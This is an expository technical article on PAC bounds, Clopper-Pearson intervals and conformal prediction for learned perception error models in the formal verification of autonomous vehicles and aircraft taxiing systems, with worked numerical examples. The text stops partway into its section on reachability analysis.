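# PAC bounds on learned error models in the formal verification of autonomous systems

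## What a PAC bound says about perception error

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an algorithm that covers every possible case, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. For a self-driving car, the requirement might be that the car never leaves its lane. The proof then has to cover the physics of the car, the program that steers it, and the camera and neural network that supply the program with the car's position. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this offline verification, as opposed to monitoring a system while it runs. Ideally, offline verification covers all possible behaviours. Where that is impractical, statistical methods cover all but a small fraction of them.

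Formal proofs about autonomous systems can handle physics and steering programs fairly well, but not cameras and perception networks, because nobody can write down how a road will look in every light. Researchers therefore replace the camera and network with an error model, which is a mathematical description, usually learned from data, of how far the network's output strays from the truth. If the error model is wrong, the conclusion of a valid proof that relies on it may not hold for the real system. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound limits how wrong the learned model can be, with a stated confidence.

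### The closed loop

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, use a lane-keeping car as their worked example. At time $t$ the car has a true state $x_t$, which consists of the position of its front axle and its heading. A camera produces a measurement $z_t$, an image that depends on the state and also on the environment $e_t$ (the light, the road surface, the paint of the lane markings). A neural network finds the lane markings in the image, and some geometry turns them into an estimate $y_t$ of two numbers: the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. From these the controller computes an action $u_t$, here a steering angle. It takes the angle between car and lane, adds a correction that grows with the distance from the centre, and stops at the limit of the steering.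 The car moves, and a standard model of vehicle motion gives the next state $x_{t+1}$. In symbols,

$$z_t = S(x_t, e_t), \qquad y_t = P(z_t), \qquad u_t = C(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t),$$

with $S$ for sensing, $P$ for perception, $C$ for control and $F$ for motion. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, divide the loop into the same four parts, and treat control and motion as known and the other two as a black box. The perception error is $v_t = y_t - g(x_t)$, where $g(x_t)$ stands for the true distance and angle.

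In this closed loop, each image depends on how the car responded to the previous one. If the estimate is off by 30 cm, the controller steers for the wrong line and the car drifts. The next images are then taken from near the edge of the lane, where the network may well be less accurate than in the middle. High accuracy on a fixed set of photographs therefore does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. A network with poor accuracy may still keep it there, because the car moves only a little between frames and one bad frame among many good ones usually does no harm. Hsieh and colleagues cite this physical smoothness as an advantage of analysing the whole system rather than the network alone.

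Engineers can write down $C$ and $F$, and they have $P$ in the sense that a network is a very large program with known weights. They cannot write down the sensor function $S$. The network in the lane-keeping example takes three-colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers, and no formula computes those numbers from a description such as "forty centimetres left of centre, wet asphalt, low sun". It is also hard to define a lane by thresholds on pixel brightness, even though it is obvious what staying in one means. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about $S$, because the environment is only partly known.

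*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) mentions physical sensor models, such as pinhole models for cameras and ray tracing for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It notes that these models are tractable but miss effects such as reflected rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a tenth-scale racing car whose controllers earlier researchers had verified in a simulated environment with clean LiDAR scans. The same controllers crashed in the real environment, and covering the reflective surfaces made the crashes much rarer.

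Designers have specified a camera model by hand in at least one case, vision-based aircraft landing. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) represents the camera's geometry as a neural network with manually chosen weights, so that a verifier can process the camera model and the controller together. But a landing approach is a simple scene, and it is hard to imagine writing such a model for a city street in the rain. One could also train a generative network to produce the images. However, Geng and colleagues point out that pixel-level verification scales badly in a closed loop, and it remains an open question whether generated images are a valid substitute for real ones.

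Most proofs therefore leave out the image and replace $S$ and $P$ with the single equation $y_t = g(x_t) + v_t$, where $v_t$ contains everything unknown. The remaining task is to find a true statement about $v_t$ that is strong enough for the proof.

### Two probabilities in one statement

Suppose the safety proof goes through as long as the estimated distance from the lane centre is off by no more than 20 cm. Call any larger error a failure. Nobody knows the true failure rate of the network, but engineers can collect test images for which they know the true position, and count. A PAC bound turns the count into a statement of the form

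$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\;\Pr_{\text{next image}}(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\;\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability is the chance that the next image produces a failure. The outer probability, which is at least $1-\delta$, is the chance that the engineers drew test data from which the calculation yields an $\varepsilon$ at least as large as that chance of failure. "Approximately correct" refers to $\varepsilon$ and "probably" to $\delta$.

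Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, explain the reasoning with a shipment of goods. An inspector cannot open every box, so she picks $n$ items at random and finds no defects. If the true defect rate were above $\varepsilon$, the probability of this result would be below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If she chose $n$ large enough that $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta$, she can claim that the defect rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the probability that this procedure produces a false claim is at most $\delta$.

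With 1,000 test images, no failure among them, and $\delta = 0.05$, the equation $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000} = 0.05$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.003$. At 95% confidence, then, the network fails on at most about three images in a thousand. (The shortcut, for $n$ clean samples at this confidence, is $3/n$.)

The 95% is the confidence in the procedure over repeated samples, not the probability that a particular bound is true. Suppose a network's true failure rate is slightly above 0.003 and many teams each test it on 1,000 fresh images. About one team in twenty will find no failures and report a false bound of 0.003, and that team cannot tell from its data that the bound is false. A bound that is far too low is much less likely. If the true rate were 0.01, a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures about once in 23,000 tries.

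$\delta$ is much easier to reduce than $\varepsilon$. The sample size grows roughly as $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, so reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0001 takes about three times as many clean images, whereas dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten takes ten times as many. A guarantee with very high confidence may still be weak if $\varepsilon$ is large, so it makes sense to check $\varepsilon$ first.

Some methods combine the two probabilities into one. Standard conformal prediction uses held-out errors to set a threshold that the next error exceeds with at most a chosen probability, taken jointly over the held-out errors and the next one. For a particular set of held-out errors, the chance of exceeding the threshold may be higher than the chosen probability. Lindemann and colleagues also cover a version that keeps a separate outer probability over the held-out data, as in the formula above, and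 the two guarantees are not interchangeable.

The bound assumes that the test images and the next image are independent draws from one fixed distribution. (Conformal prediction needs only the slightly weaker assumption that every ordering of the errors is equally likely.) A thousand consecutive frames from a single drive do not qualify, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and their errors tend to come in runs. A bound from summer images does not cover snow, because snowy images come from a different distribution. The engineers must also fix the 20 cm threshold before they look at the results, and they must not have trained the network on the test images, but these two conditions are easier to meet. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in the second condition, which is that data kept back for testing tighten the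 bound but could have been used to improve the design.

### Bounds when some images fail

A test without a single failure is a fortunate case. If $k$ of $n$ images fail, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing so few failures. Paccagnan and colleagues give the bound as the solution $\varepsilon$ of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} = \delta .$$

The left side is the probability of at most $k$ failures in $n$ independent images when the true rate is $\varepsilon$. For $k=0$ it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, as in the inspector example. With 10 failures in 1,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the solution for $\varepsilon$ is about 0.017, higher than the observed rate of 0.010.

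A model checker often needs both a lower and an upper limit on an error probability, and the Clopper-Pearson interval supplies both. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is $\delta/2$. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing that number or more is $\delta/2$. Ten failures in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 to about 0.018. Peper and colleagues build their models on this interval. Statisticians call it exact because it is calculated from the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, but it usually covers the true rate somewhat more often than the stated confidence requires, because failures come in whole numbers. The interval is therefore too wide, if anything, which is safer for a safety proof than being too narrow.

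Hoeffding's inequality is cruder and more general. For $n$ independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, it states that the observed average lies within $t$ of the true average with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2nt^2}$. To pin a failure rate down to within 0.01 at 95% confidence one sets $2e^{-2nt^2} = 0.05$ and finds

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400 .$$

That is far more than the 299 clean images needed to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.01. The inequality needs so many because it has to hold even for a failure rate of one half, where counts vary most, and it does not use the fact that a decent network seldom fails. With 1,000 clean images, its one-sided version gives only $\varepsilon \approx 0.039$, thirteen times the inspector's figure. Its advantages are that it applies to the average of any bounded quantity, such as the size of an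 error, and that it fixes the sample size before any images are collected.

### What the verifier computes

A bound on $v_t$ is not yet a statement about the car. Two families of algorithms lead from the one to the other.

Probabilistic model checking works on a model with finitely many states. For the lane-keeping car, these could be small cells of position and heading. For each cell, the model lists the cells where the car may be one step later, with a probability for each. Where the designers cannot give a probability, they leave the choice open. To find the chance of an accident within $T$ steps, the algorithm assigns 1 to every unsafe cell and 0 to all the others. In each of $T$ rounds, it then replaces the value of every remaining cell with the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the option with the highest value wherever a choice is open. The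 starting cell's final value is $\beta$, the highest probability of an accident that the model permits.

The result carries over to the real car only if the model includes everything the real car can do. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as conservative if its lowest probability of safety is no higher than the real system's probability of safety. Its example is an emergency brake whose perception outputs only "obstacle" or "no obstacle". According to the paper, engineers know well how to build a conservative model of the controller and the car's motion. Building one of the camera and the network was an open problem. Even a good estimate of each error probability does not fully solve it, because each cell of the model covers a range of distances over which the true error probability varies.

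Reachability analysis uses a set of initial states and a bound on the size of $v_t$ instead of probabilities. For each time step, it computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe during those steps.

In a toy version of the lane-keeper, the error bound determines whether the safety proof succeeds. The controller removes half of the estimated distance from the lane centre at each step, so the new distance is half the old one, plus or minus half the perception error. If the car starts within 40 cm of the centre and the error never exceeds 20 cm, the car is within 30 cm after one step, 25 cm after two and 22.5 cm after three, and the limit keeps shrinking towards 20 cm. The lane edge is at 90 cm, so the car is safe for as long as it drives. If the error can instead reach a metre, the limits become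 70, 85 and 92.5 cm, and the proof fails at the third step. Such an exact calculation isn't available for a real vehicle, so tools enclose the true sets of reachable states in simpler shapes, such as a polynomial with a margin of error around it, and the excess builds up from step to step. Geng and colleagues treat this build-up as one of the main obstacles to combining statistical bounds with reachability analysis.

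### The simplest combination

The model allows a set of errors $V$, which in the example contains all errors up to 20 cm. Suppose that at each of $T$ steps the real error falls outside $V$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that a verifier has found that the modelled system is unsafe with probability at most $\beta$, whatever values in $V$ the errors take. The probability $\beta$ comes from other sources of randomness, such as gusts of wind or the starting position, and is zero in pure reachability analysis.

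Imagine a shadow car next to the real one, with the same start, the same gusts and the same perception errors, except that whenever the real error leaves $V$ the shadow car gets the nearest error inside $V$. The shadow car always conforms to the model, so it has an accident with probability at most $\beta$. Up to the moment when an error first leaves $V$ the two cars drive identically. If the real car has an accident, then, either the shadow car has one too or some error has left $V$ along the way. The probability that at least one of $T$ events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), here $T\varepsilon$. Hence

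$$\Pr(\text{real car unsafe}) \;\le\; \beta + T\varepsilon .$$

Since $\varepsilon$ came from data, the inequality inherits the confidence of the PAC bound:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\;\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta-T\varepsilon\;\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

Geng and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for worst-case reachable sets, where $\beta = 0$, starting from an error bound that holds along a whole run. The main theorem of Peper and colleagues has the same nested form, in which the inner probability is that of a safe run and the outer probability is over the training data.

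The union bound does not require the errors at different steps to be independent. Applying the PAC bound at every step of a drive is harder to justify, because the bound limits failures only on images from the test set's distribution, and during a drive the car's own earlier errors help determine where the camera is.

Even with that granted, the guarantee is weak. With $\varepsilon = 0.003$ from the thousand clean images, $T = 100$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the guaranteed probability of safety is $1 - 0.01 - 0.30 = 0.69$. At ten frames a second, this covers ten seconds of driving, and the guarantee falls to zero after 33 seconds. Raising the 0.69 to 0.98 just by testing more requires $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which takes about 30,000 independent images without a failure.

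The union bound accounts for little of this loss. If the failures at different steps were independent, the figure would rise only to 0.73. Treating every error outside $V$ as an accident loses more, because the car would recover from most of them. The unit of sampling matters too. Chen and colleagues, who study ordinary software, sample complete execution paths of a program. If their learned model of these paths contains no violation, the same $\varepsilon$ and confidence apply to the program, with no factor $T$. By contrast, a bound on single images has to be applied at every step of the drive, and each step adds another $\varepsilon$ to the bound on failure.

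Researchers can do better in several ways. Cleaveland and colleagues and Peper and colleagues keep the errors in the model instead of counting them as accidents. They estimate a range for the probability of each perception output and have a model checker assume the worst value in every range. Geng and colleagues bound the size of the error over a whole run, separately for regions of the state space where perception is good and where it is bad, and use these bounds in reachability analysis. Waite and colleagues learn only the measurement noise that separates a real image or scan from an ideal one. They note that their test errors could yield a PAC bound, but leave its use in verification to future work. Others do without a learned error model, for instance by using the safety proof to work out how much error the controller can tolerate and then checking the real perception component against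 that limit.

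## Ranges of error probability inside a model checker

The bound $\beta + T\varepsilon$ counts every large perception error as an accident, so it is of little use for an emergency brake whose camera misses a stopped car in 5% of frames. After twenty frames the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, even though a car that brakes in nineteen frames out of twenty will usually stop in time. Engineers can instead measure how often the detector misses the car at each distance and use a probabilistic model checker to compute the probability that these misses cause a collision.

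Counting errors separately for each state also helps with feedback in the closed loop, where the controller affects which states the system visits. A test set may contain many images taken at 80 metres and few at 20, while a real approach has a different mix. The mix affects the overall error rate but not the miss rate at 20 metres, as long as distance is the only thing that affects the detector. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, make the general point that a new controller changes how often the system visits each state, but not the probability of each perception output in that state.

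### Detection rates as exact probabilities

The counts come from a confusion matrix, a table of how many test images from each true class the network assigned to each possible class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) turns such a table into a Markov chain, a finite-state model with one exact probability for each transition. Its example is a car driving past a pedestrian on the pavement. In each state, the table supplies the probability that the detector reports a pedestrian. The controller acts on the report, and the car moves to its next state. A model checker uses the chain to compute the probability that the car meets its safety requirements. The researchers could then vary the detector's recall (the share of real pedestrians that it finds) and precision (the share of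 reported pedestrians that are real) and see the effect on safety.

A detector usually finds a near pedestrian more reliably than a far one, but a single confusion matrix averages over all distances. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), a later paper by the same group, therefore uses a separate matrix for each range of distances.

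The model treats each observed rate as the true one. A detector that found 19 pedestrians out of 20 gets the same entry, 0.95, as one that found 950 out of 1,000. With only 20 pedestrians in the sample, the first detector's true rate could easily be 0.8. A model checker computes the probability of an accident to many decimal places in both cases, and its output doesn't show how large the sample was.

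### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues added confidence intervals in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They studied an experimental system that Boeing is developing to keep aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the plane's distance from the line and its angle to it. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers divided the 16-metre width into five equal bands and the angles into three (left, straight and right), and ran the network on 11,108 images for which the true distance and angle were known.

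TaxiNet put only 62% of the images in the right distance band and 70% in the right angle band. Of the 7,035 images from a plane pointing straight ahead, it classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as turned left and 148 as turned right. The model therefore uses the probabilities 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021 for these three results.

Păsăreanu and colleagues print the model's code in an extended version of the paper, so one can trace how a plane leaves the taxiway. A plane that is centred and straight wrongly steers right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network classifies it as turned left. Now right of centre and pointing right, it goes straight instead of correcting with probability 0.20. In the outermost band, it goes straight again with probability 0.17 and leaves the taxiway. These three probabilities multiply to about 0.009. The mirror-image path on the left adds almost nothing to the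 probability of leaving the taxiway, because the network recognises a left turn 96% of the time. The overall accuracy of 70% does not show this asymmetry.

The researchers also tried a filter, a set of rules about the network's internal values that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The filter rejected 18% of the images, and the system takes another picture after each rejection. With the filter, the chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves falls from about 0.9% to about 0.4%. The model checker PRISM computes such probabilities in less than a tenth of a second, even for runs ten times as long.

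These are still point estimates. To get a PAC bound, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT, which derives an algebraic formula for the probability of an accident, with every transition probability as an unknown. It uses the counts to put a confidence interval around each unknown, then looks for the lowest and highest values of the formula within those intervals. For confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals for the probability of leaving the taxiway lie below 4%. However, the formula grows very quickly, and within two hours FACT could not get beyond a horizon of $N=4$, which means three moves in the published code. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a short horizon is enough for this system because a separate planner periodically supplies a new waypoint, but three moves is very short.

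Even for three moves they had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, the network did not read any of 2,101 left-turned planes as right-turned, so the model gives this mistake zero probability. The counts only show, at 95% confidence, that it happens less than about once in 700 such images. The omission is probably harmless here, because the answer hardly changed in the one comparison that FACT could complete with these transitions included. It might matter in a better system, where accidents arise only from very rare errors.

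The confidence intervals also assume that the test images are drawn independently from the operating conditions. This matters a great deal for TaxiNet because its error rate depends on lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images. In the bright images, the network read a centred, straight plane correctly 964 times and as turned to one particular side 44 times. In the dark images, it read such a plane correctly 499 times and made the same mistake 621 times. A confidence interval computed from the bright images would not contain the error rate for the dark images at any reasonable confidence level.

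### How the algorithm picks the worst probabilities

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) allows longer runs because it needs no formula. Each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe cells as in an ordinary model, but in each round it first chooses the weights for averaging the successors' values. It gives every successor its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor and moving to the next when it reaches the upper limit.

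In the TaxiNet data, the network read 744 of 1,972 images from a plane turned to the right as straight, 211 as left and 1,017 as right. The 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are about 0.356 to 0.399 for straight, 0.094 to 0.121 for left and 0.493 to 0.538 for right. This example assumes that the chance of a later accident is 0.30 after the reading "left" (because the controller then turns the plane further right), 0.05 after "straight" and 0.01 after "right". The worst case starts from the lower limits, which add up to 0.943, and assigns the remaining 0.057 to the most dangerous readings first. "Left" rises by 0.027 to its upper limit, "straight" rises by the other 0.030 to 0.386, and "right" stays at 0.493. The worst-case chance of an accident from this cell is then 0.061, compared with 0.056 from the observed rates.

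The algorithm chooses the probabilities again in every round, so in the worst case they may differ from one step to the next. FACT looks for one set of probabilities that stays fixed for the whole run. The IMDP's result is therefore looser, but computing it takes only sorting and arithmetic, and the result remains valid if the true rates drift within their limits during a run. The same algorithm works whatever the intervals describe, and other researchers build them from samples of disturbances, such as wind, instead of perception outputs.

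### From counts to a conservative model

Confidence intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for variation in the error rate within a cell. Cleaveland and colleagues set out to cover both. If a cell covers distances from 20 to 30 metres, the detector may find 98% of cars at the near end and 90% at the far end. The cell's confidence interval is for the average detection rate, which is higher than the rate for a car at 30 metres.

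In the case study, a car with an emergency brake approaches a stationary obstacle. If the detector reports the obstacle, the controller checks the time to collision and a warning index that compares the distance to the obstacle with the braking distance. It brakes lightly if one of the two has crossed its threshold and fully if both have. If the detector reports nothing, the car doesn't brake. The requirement is that the car never comes within 5 metres of the obstacle.

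The construction first divides the distance to the obstacle into perception cells. These can have equal widths or equal numbers of images, and the choice made little difference in the experiments. They need not match the cells of the vehicle model. If a vehicle cell overlaps several perception cells, the model allows any of them to apply, and the checker uses the worst case.

Each cell then gets a Clopper-Pearson interval for its detection rate. With $m$ cells, giving each interval confidence $1-\delta/m$ ensures that all of them contain their true averages with probability at least $1-\delta$. This follows from the union bound, since each interval misses its true average with probability at most $\delta/m$. The bound is over cells, so it doesn't grow with the length of the drive.

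To cover the variation within a cell, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that gives the detection rate as a function of distance, to all the data at once. Let $w_s$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest value of the curve within cell $s$. If the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from $l_s$ to $u_s$, the model uses

$$[\,l_s - w_s,\; u_s + w_s\,].$$

The cell's average rate lies between $l_s$ and $u_s$. If the true rate varies by at most $w_s$ across the cell, then at every distance in the cell it is within $w_s$ of that average, so it lies in the wider interval $[l_s - w_s, u_s + w_s]$.

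Finally, the researchers combine this perception model with a model of the controller and the car. The vehicle model contains no probabilities. For each cell and each perception output, it lists every cell that the car could reach in the next step. In the combined model, the checker chooses the least favourable detection rate in each range and the least favourable entry in each list. It can also choose the most favourable ones, which gives an upper limit on safety. The theorem states that

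$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\;p_{\min} \le \Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \le p_{\max}\;\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta ,$$

where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that the model permits. In the notation of the simple bound, $\beta = 1 - p_{\min}$, and the term $T\varepsilon$ is gone. A missed frame now costs only as much safety as the car actually loses by it.

The theorem assumes that $w_s$ is at least as large as the true variation in every cell. The confidence $1-\delta$ accounts for chance variation in the counts, but not for a violation of this assumption, which a poorly fitting curve can cause. Over distance alone, a logistic curve can only rise or only fall. If a detector did well at 10 and 30 metres but poorly at 20, perhaps because of how a car fills the image at that distance, the curve would be too flat there and the widening too small. Cleaveland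 and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theory to future work.

Only the steepness of the curve is used here, not the detection rates it predicts. Cleaveland and colleagues did try taking the rates from the curve, but the confidence band around it failed to contain the true rates often enough. Such a band accounts for uncertainty about which S-shaped curve fits best, but not for the possibility that the true relationship isn't S-shaped. Using only the steepness relies less on the curve, but the guarantee still depends on a shape that nobody has verified.

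### Three misses in a row

Suppose that the detector found the obstacle in 950 of the 1,000 images in one cell, that the model has 40 cells and that $\delta = 0.05$. Splitting $\delta$ equally among the cells allows each cell's interval an error probability of $0.05/40 = 0.00125$, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for this cell's detection rate runs from about 0.92 to 0.97. If the car hits the obstacle after three misses in a row in this cell, the observed miss rate of 0.05 gives a collision probability of $0.05^3 = 0.000125$. The highest miss rate in the interval, about 0.076, gives about 0.00044, or three and a half times as much.

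About half of this increase comes from dividing $\delta$ among the cells. If the cell had the whole 0.05, the highest miss rate would be 0.065, and three misses in a row would have a probability of up to about 0.00028. The highest miss rate rises only slowly as cells are added. With 4,000 cells instead of 40, it would be about 0.087, provided each cell still had a thousand images. The widening can easily have a larger effect. If the logistic curve changes by 0.03 across the cell, the highest miss rate is 0.106, and three misses in a row have a probability of up to 0.0012, almost ten times the point estimate.

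Cubing the miss rate is correct only if misses in successive frames are independent at a given distance. The theorem also relies on this assumption, which is doubtful for consecutive video frames. If it holds, a miss rate of 5% is compatible in this model with a collision probability well below one in a thousand for this cell, whereas the simple bound $T\varepsilon$ becomes useless within two seconds at the same miss rate and ten frames a second.

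### Tests on a synthetic detector and on YOLO11

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method on a detector they had invented, so they knew its true detection rate at every distance. The rate followed a logistic curve, falling from about 0.92 at 10 metres to 0.5 at 35 metres and about 0.18 at 50 metres. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. For each of several cell widths, they computed the range from $p_{\min}$ to $p_{\max}$ and compared it with the share of simulated runs that were safe.

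The full method's range contained the simulated value at every cell width. Without the widening, the range contained it only for very small cells. The older approach, which uses observed rates as exact probabilities, behaved much the same but gave narrower ranges. It gives a range only because the vehicle model leaves some transitions open. The confidence band of the logistic regression did as well as the true rates, as expected, because the true rates were logistic. For the same reason, the assumption behind the widening holds by design, so this experiment can't test it.

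A harder test ran YOLO11, a widely used family of object-detection networks, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To collect data, the researchers ran 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which gave 181,000 frames with known distances. To estimate the true collision probability, they ran the emergency brake 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 runs, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70.

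| Method | Did its range contain the measured rate? |
|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | At every cell width |
| Intervals without widening | Only with small cells |
| Observed rates as exact probabilities | At no cell width |
| Confidence band of the logistic regression | Not with small cells |

The result for the observed rates is probably the most important, because 181,000 frames is a lot of data for a one-dimensional problem, and a developer could reasonably think the observed rates were good enough. Rates from slow approaches at constant speed could also support a correct prediction about fast approaches with braking, which is encouraging because counting by state is meant to allow this.

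The test has limits. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value than a narrow one, and Cleaveland and colleagues call their bounds quite conservative for wide cells in the synthetic experiment. The extra width may also have masked errors from effects that the theory ignores, such as dependence between frames. The braking system crashed two times out of three, so a correct range shows that the calculation works at that level of risk. It is weaker evidence for a system that fails once in a million approaches, where the result would depend on rare runs of misses that 500 trials can't measure. The obstacle was also the same car throughout, and the model would need a new test for another car or another road.

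### How wide the cells should be

Narrow cells contain few images, so their Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide. Wide cells contain many images, but the detection rate varies more within them, so their intervals need more widening. For the synthetic detector, consider a cell centred on 35 metres, where the rate is 0.5 and changes fastest. Suppose there are 100 images for every metre of a 50-metre approach, half of the images in the cell show a detection, and $\delta = 0.05$ is shared equally among all cells.

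| Cell width | Images in the cell | Half-width of the interval | Widening $w_s$ | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 0.165 | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| 2 m | 200 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| 5 m | 500 | 0.063 | 0.124 | 0.19 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.245 | 0.29 |

The best width here is about 2 metres, and even then the detection rate in the model can be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66, a margin of 0.16 on each side. With ten times as many images, the best width would be about a metre and the total margin about 0.08 on each side. Ten times the data would therefore only halve the range, whereas it would shrink a plain confidence interval by a factor of about three.

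More cells also make the model larger, so checking it takes more time and memory. This hardly matters if the detection rate depends only on distance. If it also depends on speed, angle and lateral position, each new variable multiplies the number of cells, and the images have to be divided among all of them.

Reducing the widening would narrow the ranges. Cleaveland and colleagues multiplied $w_s$ by factors between 0 and 1 in the synthetic experiment and found that the range still contained the measured safety at 0.7. This suggests that the method is somewhat conservative, but the theorem no longer applies at 0.7, and an engineer with a real detector doesn't know the true rates needed to choose the factor. Using a surrogate that fits the detector better than a logistic curve seems more promising, and the researchers name it as future work.

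### Using the ranges while the system runs

The emergency brake's controller uses only the latest frame. A controller that also used earlier frames could do better, since three reports of "obstacle" followed by one of "nothing" most likely mean the obstacle is still there. Scarbro and Mangal use ranges of error probability to take earlier reports into account inside a shield, a program that checks each action the controller proposes and blocks those that could be unsafe.

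The model is an interval partially observable Markov decision process (interval POMDP). The system moves with known probabilities, but the controller receives only the perception output, not the true state. For each true state, a Clopper-Pearson interval bounds the probability of each possible output. The value of $\delta$ has to cover every pair of a state and an output. The TaxiNet version has 16 states and 16 outputs, and therefore 256 intervals.

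While the system runs, the shield keeps track of how probable each state is, given the outputs so far. With exact error rates, Bayes' rule would give one probability per state. With ranges, it gives a lower and an upper limit. Scarbro and Mangal work through a case with two states in which the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An output arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if one takes 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4:

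$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54 .$$

The probability of state 1 is highest, about 0.87, with the values 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. If a proposed action is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower value, 0.54. It allows the action if the required probability is 0.5 and blocks it if the requirement is 0.6.

With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to track because the number of corners grows at every step. The shield therefore keeps a simpler set that is certain to contain the exact one, and updates it after each action and output by solving a series of linear programs. This was practical for TaxiNet and for a grid with 50 states, but too slow for a pole-balancing task with 82 states and a refuelling task with 344.

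Using the ranges reduced failures where the calculation was possible. In simulated 20-step TaxiNet runs, with error rates drawn from within the intervals, 25.5% of runs ended in failure with the shield that used the ranges, compared with 35.5% with a shield that treated the observed rates as exact probabilities. On the 50-state grid, which has only three possible outputs, the failure rates were 6% and 16%. With 200 runs in each setting, the TaxiNet difference is only suggestive, at a little over two standard errors, and the grid result is firmer.

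The drawback of using ranges is that the shield more often blocks every action and leaves the system stuck. On the grid this happened in 80% of runs, compared with 52% for the shield with exact rates, so only 14% of runs finished safely instead of 32%. In TaxiNet the shares were 21.5% and 15.5%, but slightly more runs finished safely with the ranges than without. Being stuck may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and call for help, but an aircraft can't stay on an active taxiway for long.

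The formal guarantee is weaker than the simulated results. Let $q$ be the probability with which each allowed action must be acceptable, and let $r$ be the probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in its safe states for one step. With confidence $1-\delta$ over the data, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(qr)^H$. In all four test problems $r$ was 1, and the strictest $q$ the researchers tried was 0.95. Over the 20 steps of a TaxiNet run, this guarantees safety with a probability of only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. To guarantee 0.99, $q$ would have to be about 0.9995, and a shield that strict would probably block almost every action when used with a network as inaccurate as TaxiNet.

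## Bounds on error size inside reachability analysis

The model checkers described so far need perception outputs that fall into a few classes, such as "obstacle" and "no obstacle", and they assume that errors in successive frames are independent in a given state. Reachability analysis requires neither condition. It covers every sequence of errors up to a given size, including the one that pushes the car towards the lane edge at every step, so the data are needed only to bound the size of the error.

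In the toy lane-keeper, limiting the error to 20 cm was enough to keep the car in its lane. Conformal prediction can compute such a limit from recorded errors.

### From held-out errors to a limit

Engineers run the trained network on $n$ images that they kept out of training and record the size of each error. They sort these held-out errors from smallest to largest and take the value at position

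$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit $C$ is the 95th smallest error.

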